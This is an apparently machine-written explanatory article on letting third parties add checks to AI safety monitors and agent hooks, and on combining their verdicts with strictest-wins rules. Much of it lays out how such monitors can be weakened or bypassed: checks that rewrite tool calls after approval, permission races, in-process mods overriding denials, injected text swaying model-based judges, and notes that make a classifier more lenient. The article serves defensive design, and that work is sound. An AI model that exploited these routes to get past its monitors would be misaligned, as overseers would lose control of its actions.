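# Safely letting third parties add their own checks to an AI safety monitor

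## What is an AI safety monitor, and what can go wrong when outsiders add checks to it?

An AI safety monitor is a program that inspects what an AI system is about to do and can stop it. Companies began to need these monitors when language models went from answering questions to taking actions such as sending email, editing files and moving money. Vendors often sell them as "guardrails". Many monitors accept checks from third parties, such as a customer's rule, a security company's detector or a plugin. These checks are meant to make the monitor stricter or give it more information. But they also let an outsider's code or judgement affect whether an action goes ahead, and a badly chosen or badly connected check can make the monitor worse.

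### From a model's output to a payment

A language model only produces output, usually text. To act, it needs a program around it, called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness more exactly as the software between the model and its environment, excluding the model's weights and the outside systems the agent works on. The harness offers the model a set of tools, which are operations such as running a command or sending an email. A tool call is the model's request for one of these operations, with the details filled in. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness runs the operation and returns the result to the model, and the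 cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

Suppose a company's assistant pays invoices and sends email, and a supplier's invoice for $4,200 arrives. The harness gives the model the invoice text, the company's instructions and descriptions of two tools, one for payments and one for email. The model outputs a call to the payment tool with the supplier's account number and the amount. The call is a few lines of structured text, and no money has moved yet. Before the harness carries out the call, the run reaches a hook, a fixed point where the monitor receives the proposed call and consults its checks. Each check returns a verdict (allow, deny, ask a person, or no opinion), and the monitor combines the verdicts into one. If the result is "allow", the harness sends the order to the bank and reports the payment to the model. The model may then propose a confirmation email, which is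 a new tool call and also goes through the hook. If the result is "deny", the harness skips the payment and has to tell the model so. *Kairos* (2026), a design for holding back an agent's actions at the edge of the machine, includes such a notice because an agent that isn't told of a refusal carries on as if the action had taken effect.

The hook runs before the action because nobody can reliably reverse a payment or recall an email. Another reason to check at run time as well as during development is that attackers can steer an agent's tool calls towards unsafe results without the developer noticing (Microsoft, 2026).

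The company could instead write "never pay an unlisted account" into the model's instructions, but this would not enforce the rule. The model would receive the rule in the same input as the invoice, and text in the invoice could override it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in comparing coding agents with operating systems. A sandbox, which limits what running code can reach, can't replace the monitor either. The assistant needs access to the bank to do its work, so it can still pay the wrong account without breaking out of the sandbox.

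The monitor's owner, here the company, supplies the base checks. One denies any payment to an account that is not on the list of approved suppliers. Another denies everything once the user has withdrawn the assistant's access. The added checks come from two outsiders. A payments vendor supplies a spending cap, and a security vendor supplies a check for leaked data in outgoing email. The monitor is the host, the program that loads the added checks and acts on their verdicts.

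The two added checks differ in kind, a distinction that *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) illustrates with a very similar assistant. The cap needs only a running total for each recipient and day. If the supplier has already received *s* dollars today, the new payment is *v* and the cap is *c*, the check allows the payment exactly when *s* + *v* ≤ *c*. With a cap of $10,000 and $7,000 already paid, the check blocks the $4,200 invoice. Arithmetic like this can't determine whether an email contains personal data, so the second check needs a judge, typically another model, which scores each email and blocks those above a threshold. A fallible judge will block some harmless emails and miss some leaks. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless emails but misses more leaks, and lowering it does the reverse.

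### Why owners want outside checks

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) observe in *guardscope* that a company's AI, like any other system it runs, has to follow the company's own security and compliance policies. The maker of a general-purpose monitor cannot know what those policies are. Microsoft lets customers of Copilot Studio, its service for building agents, connect a tool they wrote themselves, Microsoft's own security product or another vendor's. It calls this arrangement "bring your own protection".

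The worked example in Microsoft's developer documentation resembles the leaked-data check. A user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent proposes a call with the right address in the "to" field and an unrelated address, which the user never mentioned, in the blind-copy field. The outside service receives the call and replies that the agent must not make it, giving a reason that names the blind-copy address.

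A security vendor that specialises in such tricks will probably recognise more of them than the company would. It can also respond to a new fraud faster, because it can update its own service the same day, while a change to the monitor itself has to wait for the next release. But this means the company may be relying on a version of the check that none of its staff have examined.

### Three ways to do harm

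An added check *weakens* enforcement when its "allow" cancels a denial. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in the supplier's name with a new bank account. The base check denies the payment because the account is not on the list. The vendor's cap check returns "allow" because the sum is under the cap. If the host follows whichever verdict arrives last, or pays as soon as any check approves, the money goes to the fraudster. Both checks worked correctly, but the host treated the vendor's "allow" as permission to pay when it meant only that the amount was under the cap.

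A check *hangs* enforcement when no verdict arrives. If the security vendor's service goes down while the assistant's outgoing email is waiting for a verdict, the host must either let the email through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Copilot Studio waits one second and then runs the tool, unless an administrator has chosen blocking. The two model-based monitors that Li and colleagues tested retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action.

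*Subversion*, in which the check's code changes the host or leaks what it sees, is the broadest of the harms because it does not depend on the check's verdict. If the security vendor's check runs as an unconfined plugin inside the monitor's own process, its code can rewrite anything else in that process, including the list of approved suppliers. A check on the vendor's own servers cannot do this, but data must be sent to it. With each proposed tool call, Copilot Studio sends the user's recent prompt, the chat history, the outputs of earlier tools and the model's reason for choosing the tool. Customers cannot reduce what is sent, and Microsoft warns that some providers may store data outside the customer's region. Much of this data may be unnecessary. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a security company's guide to its own check for that interface, states that the check analyses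 only the tool's name and inputs. In the example, a vendor on the same terms would receive the company's invoices and correspondence in order to inspect one outgoing email, and could then leak them.

### Careless, malicious and deceived authors

In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), criticized designers for assuming a benign environment. Their controls contained accidents but did little to stop a user who set out to defeat them. Hosts that accept added checks face the same problem, because controls that contain a check author's mistakes may not stop one who means harm.

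A careless author forgets that an invoice may have no amount on it, and the cap check crashes. Carelessness can also cause problems where two products connect. Copilot Studio's interface accepts only a verdict on the whole call, so it can't remove a sensitive passage and send the rest. According to CrowdStrike's documentation, if an administrator sets a rule to redact data instead of blocking the request, the rule only reports what it finds, and the request goes through unredacted.

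A malicious author looks for a case that nobody tested, or supplies a harmless check and changes it in a later update. Anderson held that where the manufacturer maintains the software, as was then usual, customers cannot guarantee that it contains no "trap doors", meaning hidden ways around the controls. He also held that when hired intruders fail to break into a system, its owner has learned only that its security is unknown. If a new check works properly for a month, that is therefore decent evidence that its author was not careless, but poor evidence that the author is not malicious.

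Even when a check's author is honest and its code is exactly what the vendor promised, the text it reads can manipulate it. Suppose the leaked-data check is a prompt to a language model, which reads each outgoing email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. A job applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. Text in an email could sway the leaked-data check in the same way. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and doubts that the problem will ever be fully fixed.

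Li and colleagues found an opening for this kind of attack in both monitors they tested. Each reads the text of the action it judges, and one also reads tool output and the agent's own justification. They did not try to deceive either monitor, so their experiment doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. Vetting the vendor or reading its code would not close the opening. The cap check is much less exposed because it compares numbers, so the wording of the invoice can't change its result.

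### The reference monitor as a yardstick

Anderson proposed the reference monitor to defend against malicious users. It is a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. The report set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because its decisions are worthless if anyone can alter it. It must always be invoked, because any programs that bypass it "must be considered part of the security apparatus" and meet the same standard. It must also be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured, because people have no grounds for believing that it works unless they can analyse all of it.

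The report applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran with this protection suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The design still failed the requirements if the operating system was counted as part of the mechanism, because the mechanism then contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

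Designers of agent monitors still judge their work this way. For instance, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every tool call and makes its decisions without using any models.

Subversion violates the requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof, most clearly when a plugin can edit the supplier list. A leak leaves the mechanism intact but falls under the rule about exempt programs. If the vendor's check can read the company's correspondence and nothing controls where it sends the text, the check is part of the security apparatus, even if the company has never thought of it that way.

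If a check hangs and the host fails open, the email leaves without the check's verdict, which breaks the requirement of constant invocation. If the host fails closed, all three requirements can be met while the company is unable to send email. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) lists denying service to legitimate users among the aims of an outside attacker, but none of the requirements guards against it. A host that accepts added checks therefore also needs an availability standard.

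Constant invocation also depends on where the hook is placed. Toyoda and colleagues stress that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. An added check therefore misses any action that its host misses. Some tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the customer's program usually learns of these calls only after the operation has finished, too late for a hook in that program to stop it.

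Weakening undermines the third requirement, that people can analyse the mechanism. Suppose the company goes through its base checks line by line and proves that they deny every payment to an unlisted account. If a vendor's "allow" can override a denial, such a payment could still go through. To rule that out, the company would also have to analyse the cap check, every check it adds later, and every update to them. It could not finish that analysis for a model-based check like the one for leaked data, because the verdict depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can yet verify. The company's proof about unlisted accounts holds for the whole monitor only if the host combines verdicts so that no added check can override a base check's denial.

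## Which AI systems accept added checks today, and how are those checks connected?

Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accept added checks. These are coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, so most of their tool calls are shell commands and file edits. They connect a check much as the invoice assistant does, at a hook before a tool call. The vendors use "hook" for both the check and the point where it runs.

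Security companies already supply checks for these interfaces, and Cursor's *Hooks* lists several as partners. Snyk reviews an agent's actions for dangerous tool calls and for signs that planted text has taken over the agent. Endor Labs intercepts package installations and scans the packages for malicious code. 1Password's check confirms that a project's secrets are in place before a shell command runs.

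### One check from start to finish

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example of a check added to Claude Code. To stop the agent from deleting whole folders, a developer writes a short script and adds an entry to a settings file that specifies when Claude Code should run the script. Later, the agent proposes the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which would delete a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

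1. Claude Code reaches the event named PreToolUse, which comes just before a tool call. It has 33 events in all, covering everything from the start of a session to its end, but many of them cannot block anything.
2. The settings entry has a matcher, which names the tool that the check applies to. Here it names Bash, the tool for shell commands, and the proposed call uses Bash.
3. The entry also has an optional condition on the tool's arguments, in this case a pattern for commands that start with `rm`. The proposed command fits. If the agent had proposed `npm test`, Claude Code would have skipped the script and saved the cost of starting it.
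4. Claude Code starts the handler, which is the script, and passes it the tool's name and the full command as structured text. The script searches the command for `rm -rf`, finds it, and prints the verdict "deny" with a reason.
5. Claude Code reads the decision, cancels the call and shows the model the reason.

For a milder command such as `rm file.txt`, the script ends without printing anything. Claude Code then sends the call through its normal permission checks rather than treating the lack of output as approval. A check that can only deny a call or print nothing cannot loosen enforcement. But Claude Code also accepts "allow" from a check, which can let a call run without the permission prompt the user would otherwise see.

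The script recognises only one spelling of the dangerous command, so it misses the same deletion written another way. The condition in step 3 is also imperfect. Anthropic calls it best-effort and tells users to put hard rules in Claude Code's own permission system instead.

### Where the check's code runs

A handler need not be a script. Claude Code has five types:

- A command handler starts a program on the user's machine, as in the example.
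- An HTTP handler sends the same description of the call to a web address and reads the verdict from the reply.
- An MCP tool handler calls a tool on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to AI systems.
- A prompt handler sends the description to a Claude model along with the check author's instructions. The model answers once, with a yes or no and a reason.
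- An agent handler starts a second agent, which can read and search files for up to 50 turns before it answers. Anthropic labels this type experimental and recommends command handlers for production work.

A Claude Code plugin can also register JavaScript functions that run inside Claude Code's own process, and Anthropic calls such a plugin a "mod". *Plugin hooks*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes similar in-process functions that can change message flow, installations, startup and tool calls. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0* (2026), a blog post on two Codex releases, describes an extension inside the Codex process that intercepts the results of MCP tools. Like the unconfined plugin in the invoice example, such functions can subvert the host unless the vendor confines them in some other way.

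Command handlers run in separate processes, without access to Claude Code's memory, but a malicious one can still remove another check that the user installed. Anthropic warns that command handlers run with the user's full permissions and can change or delete any file that the user can. Those files include the user's settings file, which lists the user's checks, and Claude Code normally picks up edits to that file while running. A command handler also inherits most of Claude Code's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

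GitHub confines checks more tightly in the cloud version of its Copilot agent. According to GitHub's *hooks reference*, the checks run in a temporary Linux sandbox, and by default a firewall lets them contact only GitHub's and Copilot's own addresses. This makes it harder for a check to send a company's code to an outsider. But the sandbox contains two access tokens and the text of the user's request. No user is present to answer questions, because the agent starts with every tool permission granted.

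Some handlers run in the background while the agent keeps working. Claude Code offers these, and Codex added them in August 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*). They are useful for logging or running tests, but they cannot block a tool call, because the call may already have finished by the time they return a verdict.

### What a check receives and what it may return

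OpenAI's *Hooks* and Google's *Hooks reference* describe interfaces similar to Claude Code's. OpenClaw differs mainly in that it runs checks inside its own process. The table covers the hook that runs before a tool call, the one that can prevent an action.

| System | Where the check runs | What it receives | What it may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Separate process, web server, MCP server, Claude model or second agent; plugin functions run in Claude Code's own process | Tool name and arguments, working directory, identity of any sub-agent | Allow, deny, ask or defer; rewritten arguments; text for the model |
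| Cursor | Separate process or model prompt | Tool name and arguments, the agent's message, the user's email address, path to the transcript | Allow or deny; rewritten arguments; a message to the agent if the check denies the call |
| Codex | Separate process or, since August 2026, an MCP server | Tool name and arguments, permission mode, path to the transcript | Deny; rewritten arguments; text for the model |
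| Gemini CLI | Separate process | Tool name and arguments, path to the transcript | Allow or deny; rewritten arguments; an order to stop the agent |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw's own process | Tool arguments, identity of the agent and, where known, of the person who made the request | Block or no decision; rewritten arguments; a request for approval |

Claude Code's "defer" pauses the agent so another program can collect an answer and resume the run later. It works only when Claude Code is being run by a program rather than a person at a keyboard.

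Copilot Studio sends the chat history itself to an outside check, while Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI send only the path to the file that holds it. A check running on the same machine with the user's permissions can open that file and read the whole conversation, even if it needs to see only one command to reach its verdict.

The same verdict can have different effects in different products. Suppose a developer writes a check that returns "ask" whenever a command touches the company's live database. In Claude Code, the user normally sees a permission prompt. Cursor accepts "ask" but does not enforce it at this hook. Codex, according to OpenAI, marks the check as failed, reports an error and runs the command. Developers may well move checks between these products, because Cursor can load hooks written for Claude Code, and Codex sets some of Claude Code's environment variables so that existing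 plugins work. A developer who tested the check in only one product could lose the human review without noticing.

All five systems let a check rewrite the tool call as well as judge it. In the invoice example, the security vendor's check could delete an unexplained blind-copy address and let the corrected email go out. But the payments vendor's check could also change the account number on a payment after the base check had compared the original number with the supplier list. OpenClaw shows each check the original call, without the other checks' changes, and normally uses the last rewrite it receives. A base check there may approve one payment while the harness makes a different one, unless something examines the final version.

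Anthropic deals with part of this problem in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a classifier takes over much of the user's job of approving calls. The classifier reviews the call as the model wrote it. If a check then rewrites the call without giving a verdict, Claude Code can block the new version. The model may then propose the rewritten call itself so that the classifier can review it, and Claude Code ignores any further rewrite from the check. This protection has a large gap, because command handlers in ordinary terminal sessions can change shell commands and file edits without triggering the block.

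Text added to the model's context has a less direct effect. In Claude Code, the model reads the text at its next request, but the text does not appear as a message in the user's chat. Anthropic's examples are harmless, such as the name of the current deployment target. Anthropic advises writing plain statements of fact, since text that resembles a system command may trigger Claude's defences against planted instructions. A third party's text can still influence everything the agent does afterwards, including actions the check gives no verdict on. A rule for combining verdicts does not limit this influence, because the text isn't a verdict.

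Gemini CLI's other hooks give third parties even more power, letting them help run the agent as well as monitor it. A check can skip the model call and supply its own response. After a tool finishes, a check can trigger another tool call and replace the original result with the new one. These follow-up calls still pass through the hook that runs before tool calls, labelled with the original tool's name.

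### Toolkits and gateways

Other monitors run outside the harness's hooks, including toolkits that developers build around the call to the model. Toyoda and colleagues describe two of the best known, NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall. In NeMo Guardrails, developers use a dedicated language to specify checks on the model's input, its output and the execution of actions. LlamaFirewall combines three detectors. One looks for attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, one compares the agent's behaviour with its stated goal, and one scans the code the agent writes for security flaws. Both toolkits work largely on text, so they are better suited to checking for leaked data than to enforcing a spending cap.

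A gateway is a program on the network between the harness and its tools. Products such as agentgateway and LiteLLM Proxy pass traffic through a chain of filters, to which a company can add its own policy modules. A module at a tool gateway receives each tool call that passes through it, including the tool's name and arguments, and any other information the harness sends. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works in the same position. It makes a rule-based decision on every tool call it receives, scans tool descriptions, and checks the MCP servers that connect to it.

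A gateway, unlike a hook in the harness, keeps the check's code off the developer's machine. But the check also has less information, since it cannot read a local transcript that would show why the agent is trying to make a payment. Toyoda and colleagues note that companies write the policies for such systems in general-purpose policy languages such as Rego and Cedar, which administrators also use for non-AI software.

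### Rules, code and prompts

A Rego policy, a shell script and a prompt to a Claude model can all return "deny", but they differ greatly in how much a host can determine about them before they run.

A declarative rule states a condition and a consequence in a restricted language, and the host's own software interprets it. AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, builds each rule from a trigger, one or more predicates and an enforcement step. In the company's rule about suppliers, the trigger would be a proposed payment, the predicate would be that the account is not on the approved list, and the enforcement step would be to block the call. In Progent, another such language, rules refer to the names and arguments of tools, and the policy can only become narrower during a run. A rule that uses only the arguments of one call could forbid any single payment above $10,000, but it could not enforce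 the vendor's daily cap unless the host also supplied the running total.

The host can see which tools and arguments such a rule mentions, and the rule can do only what the language can express. Software can also compare rules with each other. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, describes one policy that stops an agent from sending email and another that requires it to message an emergency contact if a user is in danger of self-harm. If both policies are written in a well-defined formal language, an analyst can find the conflict before anyone is in danger. This analysis shows what the rules will do, but not whether they are the right rules. There is also little evidence of how they hold up under attack. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test in which attackers adapted to a policy-based monitor. The monitor, Progent, withstood the attack, but the test used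 a single attack template.

When a check is ordinary code, the host controls its input and the form of its output but usually knows little about what it does in between. The program may read the clock, contact a server or never finish, and no general method can tell from a program's text whether it will always finish. A short script is easier to judge. Google's *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks* includes one meant to stop the agent from writing secrets into files. It searches the new text for words such as "password" and for the format of one common type of access key. Anyone who reads the script can predict that it will block a harmless login page containing the word "password" and let a customer's medical history through. But Gemini CLI also lets a vendor supply thousands of lines of code, or a compiled program that the customer cannot read.

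A model prompt is the easiest kind of check to read, but its results are the hardest to predict. Cursor's documentation gives this example: "Does this command look safe to execute? Only allow read-only operations." The host can require the model to answer in a fixed format, but it cannot determine from the prompt which commands the model will pass. Testing gives an error rate on the test cases, but an attacker can choose other cases.

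Baracaldo calls asking a model to follow a policy "Pretty Please" enforcement, and advises against it wherever a concrete rule would work. FragFuse, an attack Baracaldo describes, defeated four agents whose access rules were prompts, as well as three purpose-built guard systems that rely on language models. It worked through the agents' long-term memory, so the models were evaluating material the attacker had shaped. This is good evidence against using a prompt to enforce the supplier list. The leaked-data check still needs a model to evaluate the data. Baracaldo accepts model-based enforcement for vague policies like this one, and recommends adding other layers of protection.

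Some designs use a model to write the rules and ordinary software to enforce them. In one design surveyed by Baracaldo, a model translates the text of a health insurance policy into a logic program, which then decides whether a claim is valid. A person can inspect the translated rules before they take effect, though a model still has to read each claim. In Conseca, another such design, a model writes a policy for each situation as it arises. Enforcement is then predictable, but people have little time to review the policy before it takes effect.

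A host can tell which kind of check it has only when it runs the check itself. If the security vendor connects through an HTTP handler, the company sees only a web address and the verdicts that come back. The server at that address might apply a fixed rule, run a large program or call a language model, and the vendor could switch between these without changing anything on the company's side.

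## How can verdicts be combined so that an added check only tightens enforcement?

A host can ensure that an added check only tightens enforcement by ranking the possible verdicts from loosest to strictest and acting on the strictest one it receives. In the invoice example, the base check's denial then outranks the cap check's "allow", so the host blocks the fraudulent payment. This guarantee depends on conditions that several current products don't meet. The rule also lets a mistaken denial from any one check block the action.

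### The strictest verdict wins

Verdicts rank from least to most strict as allow < ask < deny. "Ask" is in the middle because a person may still approve or refuse the action. The combined verdict is the strictest verdict that any check returns, and a check that returns no verdict leaves it unchanged. If no check returns a verdict, the host uses a default verdict, which counts as one of the base verdicts.

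Let *B* be the combined verdict on an action before the company adds a check, and let *v* be the new check's verdict on the same action.

1. The new combined verdict is max(*B*, *v*).
2. A maximum is never smaller than either of its parts, so max(*B*, *v*) ≥ *B*.

Adding a check can therefore raise the verdict or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. This tightening-only property holds even if the check is careless or malicious, because the proof assumes nothing about the quality of *v*. If the company has proved that its base checks deny every payment to an unlisted account, it does not have to analyse the vendor's verdicts to know that the proof still holds. The order of the checks doesn't matter, because a maximum is the same in any order.

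Adding a third-party check can't loosen enforcement, but removing one or updating it to be more lenient can. Even then, the verdict is at least as strict as the base checks require.

The proof also rests on four assumptions:

- *Every check judges the same fixed action, and the harness carries out exactly that action.* Otherwise *B* and *v* are verdicts on different things, and their maximum means nothing.
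- *No check can rewrite the action.* A check that changes the account number after the base check has approved the payment gets round the supplier list without ever returning "allow".
- *No check can alter another check's state.* A vendor's check that can add accounts to the supplier list can change *B* itself.
- *The base verdict always counts.* The host must wait for it and include it, even when another check has already approved.

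Even when all four hold, the property covers one action at a time, and a denial may change what the agent tries next.

### XACML and Cedar

Administrators of ordinary software had to reconcile conflicting policies long before AI agents existed, and agents have brought the problem back. Baracaldo observes that companies need their AI applications to comply with several overlapping policies at once, but today's tools tend to handle one at a time.

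OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines a standard language for access policies. An XACML policy returns one of four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when the policy doesn't cover the request, and Indeterminate when an error occurs during evaluation. Whoever assembles the policies chooses a combining algorithm, which turns the policies' results into one.

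Under *deny-overrides*, the strictest-wins rule, a single Deny decides the outcome however many policies permit the request, according to *Combining algorithm*, a guide from Axiomatics, which sells XACML software. Under *permit-overrides*, a single Permit decides it, so the cap check's approval would let the fraudulent invoice through. According to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, if no policy permits the request and one fails with an error, the result under permit-overrides is Indeterminate even if another policy denies it, presumably because the failed policy might have permitted it. Permit-overrides suits cases where one valid reason should be enough, such as emergency access to medical records, but it is the wrong rule for a host that accepts checks from outsiders.

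*First-applicable* takes the first Permit or Deny it reaches, so the result depends on the order of the checks. If the cap check comes first, the company pays the fraudster. If the base checks come first, an added check can't cancel their denials, but it also can't block anything they have permitted, which defeats the purpose of adding it.

The names of these algorithms can mislead. *Deny-unless-permit* permits a request as soon as one policy does, though its name sounds cautious. In *The Logic of XACML*, Ramli, Nielson and Nielson complain that the standard defines its procedures in English paragraphs, which leads to misinterpretation, and they supply a formal version. The ITU (2013) edition lists twelve algorithms, four of them "legacy" variants of deny-overrides and permit-overrides, so a vendor who promises only "deny-overrides" has not fully specified what happens in every case.

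In Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, each policy either permits or forbids requests. Cedar's fixed rule is to allow a request only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. Outsiders who can add only forbid policies can therefore only tighten enforcement, but letting them add permit policies could loosen it, because a new permit can approve a request that Cedar would otherwise deny by default. Cedar's design satisfies the first three assumptions during evaluation, since a policy can read the request and the data about users and resources but can't change either.

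When a Cedar policy raises an error, Cedar skips it, decides from the remaining policies and reports the error alongside the decision. Suppose the payments vendor writes a forbid policy for any payment above $10,000, and a payment request arrives with no amount. The comparison fails, Cedar skips the policy, and the request succeeds if a permit policy matches. The tightening-only property still holds, because the result is the same as if the vendor had never supplied the policy. But the company's own forbid policy can fail in the same way, and then the decision omits a base verdict. Denying every request on which a policy raises an error would close this gap, but one faulty policy could then block every request. Cedar can also check policies against a declared data format before anyone uses them, which catches many such mistakes, including failing to allow for a missing field.

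### How coding agents rank verdicts

Claude Code runs the checks at its PreToolUse hook in parallel and then combines their verdicts. According to Anthropic, "deny" overrides "defer", which overrides "ask", which overrides "allow". If a script signals a block through its exit code, also printing "allow" does not undo the block. Claude Code does not honour "defer" in interactive sessions or in any turn where the model proposes several tool calls, so "defer" overrides "ask" only outside those cases.

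Claude Code runs the checks first, then applies the deny rules in the settings, the ask rules, the permission mode (which sets how much the agent may do without asking), the allow rules, and finally an approval function that an application built on Claude Code may supply. Even when a vendor's check returns "allow" for a command that publishes code, Claude Code still blocks the command if the company has a deny rule for it, and still prompts the user if the company has an ask rule. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules, even more specific ones, so a ban on all Amazon cloud commands also blocks a harmless listing command that another rule allows. A check's denial holds even in the mode that skips nearly all permission prompts, according to Anthropic's guide for application developers.

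However, if no deny or ask rule covers the command, the vendor's "allow" can remove the default permission prompt. That prompt doesn't count as a base verdict of "ask", because Claude Code shows it only when nothing earlier has decided the call. Anthropic has limited this power, so a check's "allow" can no longer approve deleting a critical folder such as the user's home directory, reading from a network path, or editing a file while the agent is still planning.

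The same weakness is easier to see in Crush, a coding agent from Charm. Charm's guide to Crush hooks ranks deny above allow and allow above no opinion, so adding a check can only move the result up this ranking. But moving from "no opinion" to "allow" loosens enforcement, because Crush shows a permission prompt for "no opinion" and skips it for "allow". The two-line proof is valid for any ranking, but it protects the user only if the host treats higher-ranked verdicts more strictly. Docker's *Permissions* describes a similar problem in Docker's agent, which checks deny patterns first, then allow, then ask, so a new allow pattern can remove a request for confirmation.

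OpenClaw avoids the difficulty by not letting ordinary checks approve anything. In its *Tool call policy hooks*, a block is final and "block: false" means no opinion. A check can also request approval from a person, and OpenClaw denies the call if nobody answers. A check cannot grant exceptions to the host's own sandbox, approval and channel policies.

| System | A base check denies, an added check allows | No base check has an opinion, an added check allows |
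|---|---|---|
| XACML, deny-overrides | Denied | Permitted |
| XACML, permit-overrides | Permitted | Permitted |
| XACML, first-applicable | Depends on the order | Permitted |
| Cedar | Denied | Permitted, instead of the default denial |
| Claude Code, PreToolUse | Denied | Usually runs without the default prompt |
| Crush | Denied | Runs without the default prompt |
| OpenClaw | Denied | Host's own policies decide |

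The middle column gives the usual test of a combining rule, which most of these systems pass. The last column shows how an added check can loosen enforcement without overriding any other verdict.

### Where Claude Code breaks the assumptions

A check at PreToolUse can return a new version of the tool call, which breaks both of the first two assumptions. Because Claude Code runs checks in parallel, a base check can be evaluating the original call while an added check is replacing it. Crush merges the changes from several checks. If one check replaced the account number on a payment and another replaced the amount, the harness would make a payment that neither the model nor any check had proposed as a whole. OpenClaw limits this problem for human reviewers by freezing the call at the first request for approval, after which later checks can block the call but not change it. Checks that ran before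 the freeze have still evaluated the original version.

Claude Code's auto mode partly restores the first assumption, because it can refuse a rewritten call until the classifier has reviewed the new version. Anthropic explains that in many sessions its server performs the review as part of the model's own request, so the review happens before any check can change the call. If the model repeats the rewritten call exactly in its next response, the added checks run again and may still deny it or send it to the user.

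Command handlers in terminal sessions are exempt, so the assumption fails there, though not in every case. Claude Code can still refuse the rewritten call if a check changed an earlier call in the same response or if a command asks to run outside the sandbox.

A different hook, PermissionRequest, runs when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission. Its checks can answer for the user and return permission updates, such as a new allow rule or a change of permission mode. Some updates last for the session, while others go into a settings file and affect later sessions. These updates break the third assumption. For example, a check could approve one harmless test command and add a rule that allows every command beginning with the same word, which would loosen enforcement for future calls. Existing deny and ask rules still take precedence over the new allow rule. A check can switch the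 session to the mode that skips nearly all prompts only if the user made that mode available at launch.

The same hook can break the fourth assumption. An application built on Claude Code may have its own approval function, or callback. When a call reaches the callback, Claude Code runs the PermissionRequest checks alongside it, and the first decision applies. Suppose the company's callback would refuse a payment, but takes two seconds to look up the account in the supplier list. If a vendor's check approves the payment after a tenth of a second, the approval applies. If the list responded fast enough, the refusal would apply instead, so a test of the two together might not reveal the problem.

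The callback may also never run, because an earlier step, such as an allow rule, can approve the call first. Anthropic warns that this silently bypasses any checks developers put in the callback. It advises putting them at PreToolUse instead, where they run before every call except one that ends the conversation. This also removes the base verdict from the race, because a denial at PreToolUse stops the call before Claude Code asks anyone for permission.

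One check can influence another without changing its settings. A check that runs inside an application can attach a note to a tool's result for the auto mode classifier to read. Anthropic cautions that the classifier may treat a user statement relayed in such a note as evidence of what the user wants. A careless or malicious check could therefore make the classifier more lenient about later actions, even if the check itself returned "no opinion" on each of them.

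The largest exception to the strictest-wins rule is mods, the plugins whose functions run inside Claude Code's own process. A mod can return its verdict after the PreToolUse checks have finished. If the machine has no organisation-managed settings and no login from one of Anthropic's Team or Enterprise plans, the mod can approve a call that a deny rule refused or another check blocked. With managed settings or such a login, the denial stands by default. The strictest-wins rule applies to ordinary hooks in both cases, but an individual user who installs a mod also has to trust its approvals.

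### What the rule costs

When any check can block an action, each added check can also block good actions by mistake. Suppose *n* checks each block a share *p* of good actions, and their errors are independent. A good action gets through only if every check passes it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the combined rate of false blocks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, five checks together block 4.9% of good actions, and twenty block 18.2%.

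These figures are for single actions, but an agent's task usually takes many. If a task takes twenty good actions and each goes through five such checks, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real checks are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual but harmless command may trigger several at once. If twenty checks each have a 1% false-alarm rate, their combined rate could be anywhere from 1%, if their false alarms all fall on the same actions, to 20%, if they never overlap. Independence would give about 18%, which is near the top of that range, so a host that plans for 18% is being cautious.

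Adding checks also reduces the number of dangerous actions that get through. Five independent checks that each missed half of all attacks would together miss about 3%. This benefit is less certain than the drawback, because an attacker can look for an attack that every check misses, and checks built on the same language model may well miss the same attacks.

Running fewer checks on each action reduces unnecessary denials. For example, a leaked-data check that runs only on outgoing email cannot block a payment. Owners can also restrict whose checks can deny actions. Claude Code has a setting that lets administrators turn off checks from users, projects and ordinary plugins, leaving the ones the organisation manages, but users then lose the benefit of the others.

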